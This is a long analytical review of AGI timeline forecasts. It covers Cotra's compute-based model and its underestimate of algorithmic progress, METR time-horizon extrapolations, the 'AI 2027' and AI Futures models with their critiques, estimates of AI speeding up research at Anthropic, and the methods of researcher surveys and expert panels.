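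Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They made a smaller error in not accounting for companies running their training for longer. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra assumed would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. These rates are close to the two in the invented example, since the computation required halves about every two and a half years at the assumed rate and in under eight months at the real one.

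Effective compute, which is the computing power used in training adjusted upward for better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady 3.6 times a year that takes 22 years, and at 10.7 it takes fewer than 12. (Cotra's median was later than 22 years because she expected growth to slow.)

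Cotra based the faulty figure mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she thought researchers progress faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly. Alexander thinks she should have shortened it instead, because matching the 2012 system was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had plenty. Even without the adjustment, halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only 1.7 times a year, so most of the error came from the choice of study.

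Cotra wrote in her report that, of its four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. He also thought the model's results were too certain because it used a single fixed value for such rates instead of a range.

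Alexander's own test in 2022 couldn't show how much the date depended on algorithmic progress alone, because he changed several assumptions at once. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth and slower falls in chip prices, but he also assumed faster algorithmic progress. Most of these changes pushed the date later, while faster algorithmic progress pulled it earlier. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much.

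When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because it matches what many forecasters now believe, but agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than agreement with an observed event. The data confirm that Cotra was right to expect computation to drive progress, and they correct her estimate of its speed, but they can't yet confirm her estimate of how much computation is needed.

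### Is the brain relevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had attacked that estimate in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue with imaginary opponents. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of even one of them makes the date unreliable.

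Yudkowsky thinks forecasters can't use the brain to estimate how much computation AGI will need, because the brain uses computation so differently from any machine that people will build. He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks that anyone who knew how brains and future AIs use computation would find a prediction based on matching the brain's computation just as useless.

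Yudkowsky's historical example is Moravec, who used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008 but did not become intelligent. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, though Moravec also gave the later date of 2028. Cotra's defenders can answer that she fixed Moravec's mistake by counting the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replies that each new forecaster corrects the last one's choice of biological quantity but still assumes that some biological quantity must be the right one.

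The comparison with watts is effective against the argument that a resource must matter because the brain uses it. It is less effective against computation in particular, because AI models have improved fairly regularly as developers trained them with more computation, and there is no similar record for watts. But this record only supports using computation to measure progress. It gives no reason to think that human-level ability requires 10³³ FLOP rather than 10²⁸ or 10⁴⁰, so Cotra still had to rely on the brain for that estimate.

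Yudkowsky also doubted that better algorithms reduce the computation that a given method needs at a steady rate. If they did, he wrote, someone with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go professionals, should have been able to match it. In 2006 nobody could train the deep networks that AlphaGo relied on. He expected the builders of AGI to find a different method, and this part of his essay comes closest to the input that failed.

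Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents also reasonably ask how he can know that the calculation's date is too late if the calculation gives no information about when AGI will arrive. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims, that the method is uninformative and that he expects AGI sooner. The shift to earlier dates since 2021 supports the second claim but is little evidence for the first.

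Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the framework more modestly on his blog, Cold Takes, as better at putting bounds on AI's arrival than at pinpointing it. On this reading, 2050 is roughly the date by which brute force would probably work if nobody found anything better, so finding faster algorithms would not discredit the framework. But the model also gave only about an 8% chance of arrival before 2030, and anyone who used it to judge whether AI was urgent needed that figure to be right as well.

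Cotra's answer was also conventional enough to raise suspicion. Yudkowsky cites a rule, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra did with her median. Some readers suspect that social pressure shaped her estimate, though one of them, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, admits that this is hard to disprove. Alexander noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because all six use the same estimate of the brain's speed, or a similar one for animals, and the same trends in prices and spending.

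In his retrospective, Alexander argued that the stranger anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out. When he kept only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the date barely changed. A critic replied that month by describing an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but allows for the Second Coming at one end of the range and helpful aliens at the other. The two may cancel out, but a government would still question the rest of the forecast. Averaging reduces random errors in several measurements of the same thing, but it can't help if the forecaster has no sound way of producing the estimates. The critic thought that counting the computations of nematodes was a sign that the forecaster had no such method.

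They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's new route had appeared. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Alexander calls this a small kink in the trend. The critic considers it the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic is right that this change weakened the link between training computation and ability on which Cotra's model depends. But it is much smaller than the break Yudkowsky described, because these systems are still large networks trained in much the same way.

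### What critics could do with the model

Cotra's model allowed people to disagree about one number at a time. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", commented under the 2020 announcement that the model was to AI forecasting what climate models are to climate forecasting. He thought Cotra's estimates of the required computation were much too high, but he could replace them and keep the rest of the model. Someone who believes data will be the bottleneck can likewise enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement.

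This flexibility also means that an accurate date is poor evidence for the reasoning behind it. In the invented example, faster algorithmic progress cut the wait from 24 years to 13. A forecaster could get the same 13 years with the slower progress by assuming an initial gap 25,000 times smaller. If AGI then arrived after 13 years, nobody could tell from the date alone which forecast had the right assumptions. Measurements of algorithmic progress could settle part of the question, as they did for Cotra, but nobody can measure how much computation AGI requires until somebody has built it.

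Yudkowsky proposed instead admitting that nobody knows the date and planning for at most two years' warning. Cotra had considered extrapolating from what AI can already do, but rejected this in 2021 because people couldn't agree on how to measure progress towards human ability. Some thought AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and human-level AI was a thousand years away, while others thought vision, hearing and language were solved and only had to be combined.

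## How do forecasters extrapolate from what AI can do now?

Many forecasters now start from what AI can already do, an approach Cotra rejected in 2021 because there was no agreed measure of progress. The measure they use most is the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes estimates of it, and anyone can extend the trend to the length at which they think AI could do a programmer's job. This avoids estimating how much computation the brain uses, but forecasters still have to choose that length and predict the shape of the trend and how much AI will speed up its own development.

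### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives skilled people a set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The task length at which the curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. A horizon of three hours refers to tasks that take skilled people three hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

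A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 99% would be about 20 seconds. That last figure is unreliable because it lies far from most of the data, but it shows why a model with a long horizon may still need someone to check its work.

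The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are mostly self-contained and a computer can score them. The people timed for comparison were competent but new to the tasks. An engineer who already knew the code would be faster, so horizons measured against such engineers would be shorter.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is easy to calculate:

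months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In April 2026 the horizon at 80% success was 3 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 667 times as long. The base-2 logarithm of 667 is 9.4, so the horizon would have to double 9.4 times to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, that would take 37.5 months, until about mid-2029. At 5.5 months per doubling, it would take 51.6 months, until August 2030.

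| Target at 80% success | Hours | Doublings | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 5.5 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 working months | 250 | 6.4 | Mid-2028 | March 2029 |
| 1 working year | 2,000 | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | August 2030 |
| 3 working years | 6,000 | 11.0 | December 2029 | April 2031 |
| 10 working years | 20,000 | 12.7 | July 2030 | February 2032 |

Forecasters have used all four targets. The shortest and the longest come from the original "AI 2027" model, for which two authors forecast a milestone similar to the Automated Coder (AC). The longest is 80 times the shortest, a difference of about two years at the faster rate.

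No measurement can show which target horizon is right, because AC is defined by a company's choice between its engineers and its AI, not by task length. Kokotajlo cut his target horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 impressed him. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Changing the milestone can matter even more. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Under her own definition, AI research is fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary".

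The horizon also depends on the type of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources than it is on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, and a factor of three equals about six. A forecaster can therefore move the date by almost two years by choosing which kind of work the horizon should describe.

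*METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at only 3.5 months, but acknowledges that AI companies concentrate on coding, the one area these tasks cover. It offers three possible explanations for the trend, at least one of which must be true: AI may max out the tests without becoming AGI, the fast pace may be temporary, or AGI may be on track for the late 2020s. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), already states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

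### titotal's critique of the first "AI 2027" model

The scenario "AI 2027" came out in April 2025 with a model for predicting when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code.

The critique was mainly about the shape of the trend. "AI 2027" gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which the doublings get faster. The choice greatly affects the date. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in 25 months, by May 2028 instead of mid-2029. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …),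 so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029. Tripling the target horizon would delay the date by about two months instead of six.

titotal pointed out that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves, and drew two that fitted METR's past results closely. One led to an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other to a horizon of a few months. The data could not show which was right, so the date came from the authors' choice of curve.

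The model also left out some of the uncertainty. Every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own chart had clear error bars. The doubling time was based on the recent fast pace instead of the longer trend. titotal compared this with Moore's law, since growth in the number of transistors on a chip has often run ahead of its long-term trend for a while and then fallen back. titotal also said that the developers had done very little to check the model against past data, and that their write-up misdescribed parts of the code.

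Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for errors before it came out. He accepted some of the points and promised to change the write-up, but he disagreed with titotal about method. Lifland and his co-authors released a revised model that June, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. One reader, who had commented on titotal's draft, defended the model as a useful way for its authors to set out their beliefs, but agreed that it gave people who doubted those beliefs no reason to adopt them.

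Later results partly support the forecast. The increase from 15 minutes to 3 hours by April 2026 is 3.6 doublings in a little over a year, or one every three to four months, so the recent pace was a better guide than the longer trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between. titotal's main objection still stands, though. Steady doublings and slowly accelerating ones look much the same over a single year but lead to very different dates.

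### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced the criticised model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding at AI companies, until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power, so research as a whole speeds up less than coding does.

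In the next stage, AI takes over what researchers call taste, the judgement needed to choose experiments and interpret their results. AI with better taste learns more from each experiment. Its discoveries make algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and produces AI that is better at both coding and research. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion.

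The first version used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute AC would require. Both its inputs and its methods have since changed.

| Update | Main inputs | Resulting forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Horizon doubles every 5.5 months; Kokotajlo's target for AC is 3 years | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Horizon doubles every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland); Kokotajlo's target is 1 year | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
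| August 2026 | Two further methods, based on coding speed-up and company revenue | AC: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April change, including that METR's new version of its measurements showed a faster trend and that three new models had kept up the fast pace. With a starting point of 3 hours, the simple formula gives April 2031 using Kokotajlo's December inputs and mid-2029 using his April inputs. About 14 of the 23 months between those dates come from the faster doubling, and about nine come from the shorter target, which was a matter of judgement.

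The model's dates are earlier than the formula's, probably because it also allows for AI that speeds up research and for doublings that get easier. The second assumption has a very large effect. When one reader of the December version made each doubling as hard as the last, AC didn't arrive in the model until 2042.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

By August the group had come to regard the horizon method as serviceable but very weak, and its preferred method was now based on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

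months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. That gives 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The uplift at AC is less uncertain than the horizon at AC, but the current uplift is disputed. An experiment by METR had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In a survey that April, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

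The doubling time also came largely from what employees said. Reported uplift at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 had doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above its long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. They argued that employees probably exaggerate, but that exaggeration affects the growth rate only if it increases over time.

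METR (2026) gives reason to doubt even that rate. In its survey that spring, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. These estimates imply that the gain above 1 had been doubling every seven months and that the next doubling would take about 20 months. They measure the value of work rather than coding speed, for which the median answer was a factor of 3. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

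All three August methods gave similar dates for AC, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because the same three people chose the inputs for each method. The forecasters' ranges were also very wide. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of AC after October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate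 were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

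The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits the data when the unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to more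 complex work.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%, whereas Cotra's critics could replace any number in her 2020 calculation. METR acknowledged that this was less than ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

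In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From twice as fast to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That matches attributing 80% of a doubling in speed to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74, whereas 80% of the extra speed on an ordinary scale would give 1.8. The uncertainty in METR's estimate also affects this factor. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives AI a factor of 1.2, and if progress is three times as fast, it gives 2.4.

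Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. When the group graded "AI 2027" in February, it had found AI's speed-up of research at only 17% of the level the scenario predicted, but now it calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large surprise could mean that the model was wrong, the new estimate is too high, or both. The group mostly took it as evidence against the model and then produced new dates for SAR by several methods.

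| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027, if better software can sustain the explosion by itself |
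| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

When a method gives two dates, the choice between them depends on a further assumption. The index method gives the later date if forecasters take employees' reports at face value, and the earlier one if they assume that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up as AI improves, and including it would make the dates earlier. The methods overlap because several rely on the same company's data or its employees' reports.

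The February date needs particular caution. The group got it by keeping only the simulations that matched the new speed-up, and these had been very rare in the August forecasts. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet contribute much on its own to the most important work. When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

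### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of overall progress would require researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is fast. Employees at Anthropic had reported a factor of 12.

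Karthik Tadepalli first accepted a similar calculation but then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that the factor of 12 came from informal polls in which employees answered with emoji. He tests such reports by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, and he doubts that its researchers would agree.

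OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the newest models rather than use GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli estimates that this would make overall progress 10 to 12% faster. The answer leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, and Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher.

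Tadepalli also argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that having twice the trend level of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. The public evidence does have this gap, but its effect may be smaller than Tadepalli thinks. Dividing METR's factor of two by 1.24 still leaves 1.6, not far below the 1.7 that Lifland's group attributes to AI. The objection is stronger if the true acceleration is close to 1.3, because extra experiments could then explain most of it.

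Google DeepMind's progress also casts doubt on the view that help from AI now decides which company leads. Tadepalli notes that its public models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's during 2026, although its results on automating research look less impressive than what METR describes at Anthropic. METR studied only AI research, and faster AI research is no reason to abandon the view that progress towards Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will stall for lack of data from other fields. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, also puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%.

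### Can AI supply the judgement?

The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Model measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers, and assumes that AI gains three for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. *AI Takeoff*, a post by ronbodkin (2026) on the forum LessWrong, presents a variant that splits taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results soon show whether it was right. The other is judging whether a better score means anything outside the test, which is much harder to check. Nobody has measured well how fast this second skill improves. If it gains three standard deviations a year, like the first, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If it gains only half a standard deviation a year, TED-AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029.

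## Can a survey, a panel or an insider's word replace technical reasons?

Few people who hear a date for AGI will examine a model of research taste. They are more likely to ask what experts think, which they can learn from a poll of researchers, a standing panel of forecasters or someone who has worked inside an AI company. Any of these may be good enough, depending on how the experts formed their opinions and what the listener has to decide.

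### What reasons add, and what they don't

If a forecaster gives reasons, others can find the faulty part, as Cotra's critics did with her rate of algorithmic progress. If she had published only "2050", they could have said little more than that the date felt too late.

Reasons also help people find out what they disagree about. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between them, he found that they agreed on more than he had expected. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Both thought the gap wasn't huge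 and that even the lower figure called for a plan.

METR (2025) tried to pinpoint what people disagree about in cases like this. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much acceleration and social change they would expect in several hypothetical situations. If two people give the same answer about a situation, they disagree only about whether it will happen.

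Few listeners can judge the technical reasons for a date. A lay reader in 2020, for example, had no way of knowing that a study of image recognition was a poor guide to algorithmic progress in general. Such a reader has to take a long calculation on trust, just like a date given without reasons, and may trust it more than it deserves.

A forecaster can also use a model to rationalise a hunch, by adjusting the inputs until the resulting date looks right. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that people who disagree about whether the time horizon's doubling speeds up can end up with "vastly different predictions". In November, when METR's figures didn't fit their model, they reached new dates largely by other methods. That may well have been the right response, but it means the forecast depended more on their judgement than on the equations.

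Published reasons are still useful to people who can't follow them. Someone who can't read the code of the first "AI 2027" model can at least read what titotal found when checking it and how Lifland replied. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to routinely test influential AI forecasts as thoroughly as other teams test climate models.

The best argument for collecting opinions instead is statistical. If forecasters make different mistakes, some will be too early and others too late, and the average will be closer to the truth than most of them. How much closer depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If each forecast has a typical error of σ years and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is

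σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If forecasts are typically off by 20 years and their errors are independent, averaging 100 of them cuts the typical error to 2 years. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging 100 forecasts cuts it only to 11.1 years, and averaging 10,000 still leaves 11.0.

AI forecasters' errors are probably correlated, since they read the same papers and watch the same models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows well-known forecasters from 2023 to 2026. Only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People who respond sensibly to the same news will move together, but twenty of their forecasts therefore contain much less information than twenty independent ones would.

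### A survey of 2,778 researchers

The best-known attempt to pool opinion is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied (15%). They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply.

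For each milestone, half the respondents gave the number of years within which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for one question). The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The team described the most advanced milestone in two ways.

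| Name | Definition | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and both excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Yet the dates by which respondents gave the two milestones a 50% chance are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

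The individual answers are just as hard to reconcile. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 40 years. When the question was about every occupation, the median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job first could easily make the whole milestone seem further away. Some respondents may also have had adoption in mind despite the instruction to disregard it.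 Even Sarma and colleagues, whose review is otherwise careful about definitions, make this mistake when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment.

Other changes of wording had large effects too. When asked about AI doing every task, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. But the median chance of AI doing every task by then was 30%, even though those tasks include AI research.

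Pooling can't remove errors of this kind, because a question's wording may bias everyone who reads it in the same direction. Pooling also requires choosing how to combine the answers. An arithmetic mean of the years is useless, since Grace's team had to enter "never" as 100 million years. Averaging probabilities works better but can produce a view that hardly anyone holds. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 close to 0%, while many others put it close to 100%.

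Adamczewski found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. When he combined the answers to the two questions and used medians, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that medians are the better choice, and recommends showing the range of opinion instead of a single year. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%.

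Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She argues that every policy on AI already involves a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. She also warns that the numbers are rough and should prompt further analysis. This seems a fair account of what the survey can do. It can't show which of 2047 and 2116 is the better estimate, but if a quarter of researchers give more than a 60% chance by 2048, clearly more than a few enthusiasts take early arrival seriously.

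### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a smaller, more selective exercise, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Since June 2025 it has repeatedly questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Because the same people answer many questions about the near future, the institute can measure which groups forecast well.

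Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a much stricter definition than most. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

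The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It is easy to quote 2050 as the date with even odds, but the condition makes the overall chance lower. A forecaster who gave exactly the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers and may not match any one expert's view.)

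The medians are also hard to interpret without the experts' reasons. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take about two and a half years or more. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have thought more carefully about one question than the other.

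The wording also made the outcome depend on whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so panelists' probability estimates combine a view about AI with a view about their colleagues. The institute asks some questions this way because it can score them later even if people still disagree about what happened. An earlier question of this kind led to a long dispute.

In the panel's first round, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for actual progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household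 robot until mid-2032, and Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well below one in a thousand.

Respondents were choosing the "best match", so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow", which partly addresses this objection. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But calling so much progress slow may have made the faster scenarios seem more normal, and measuring that effect would require asking similar people the same question with different scenarios.

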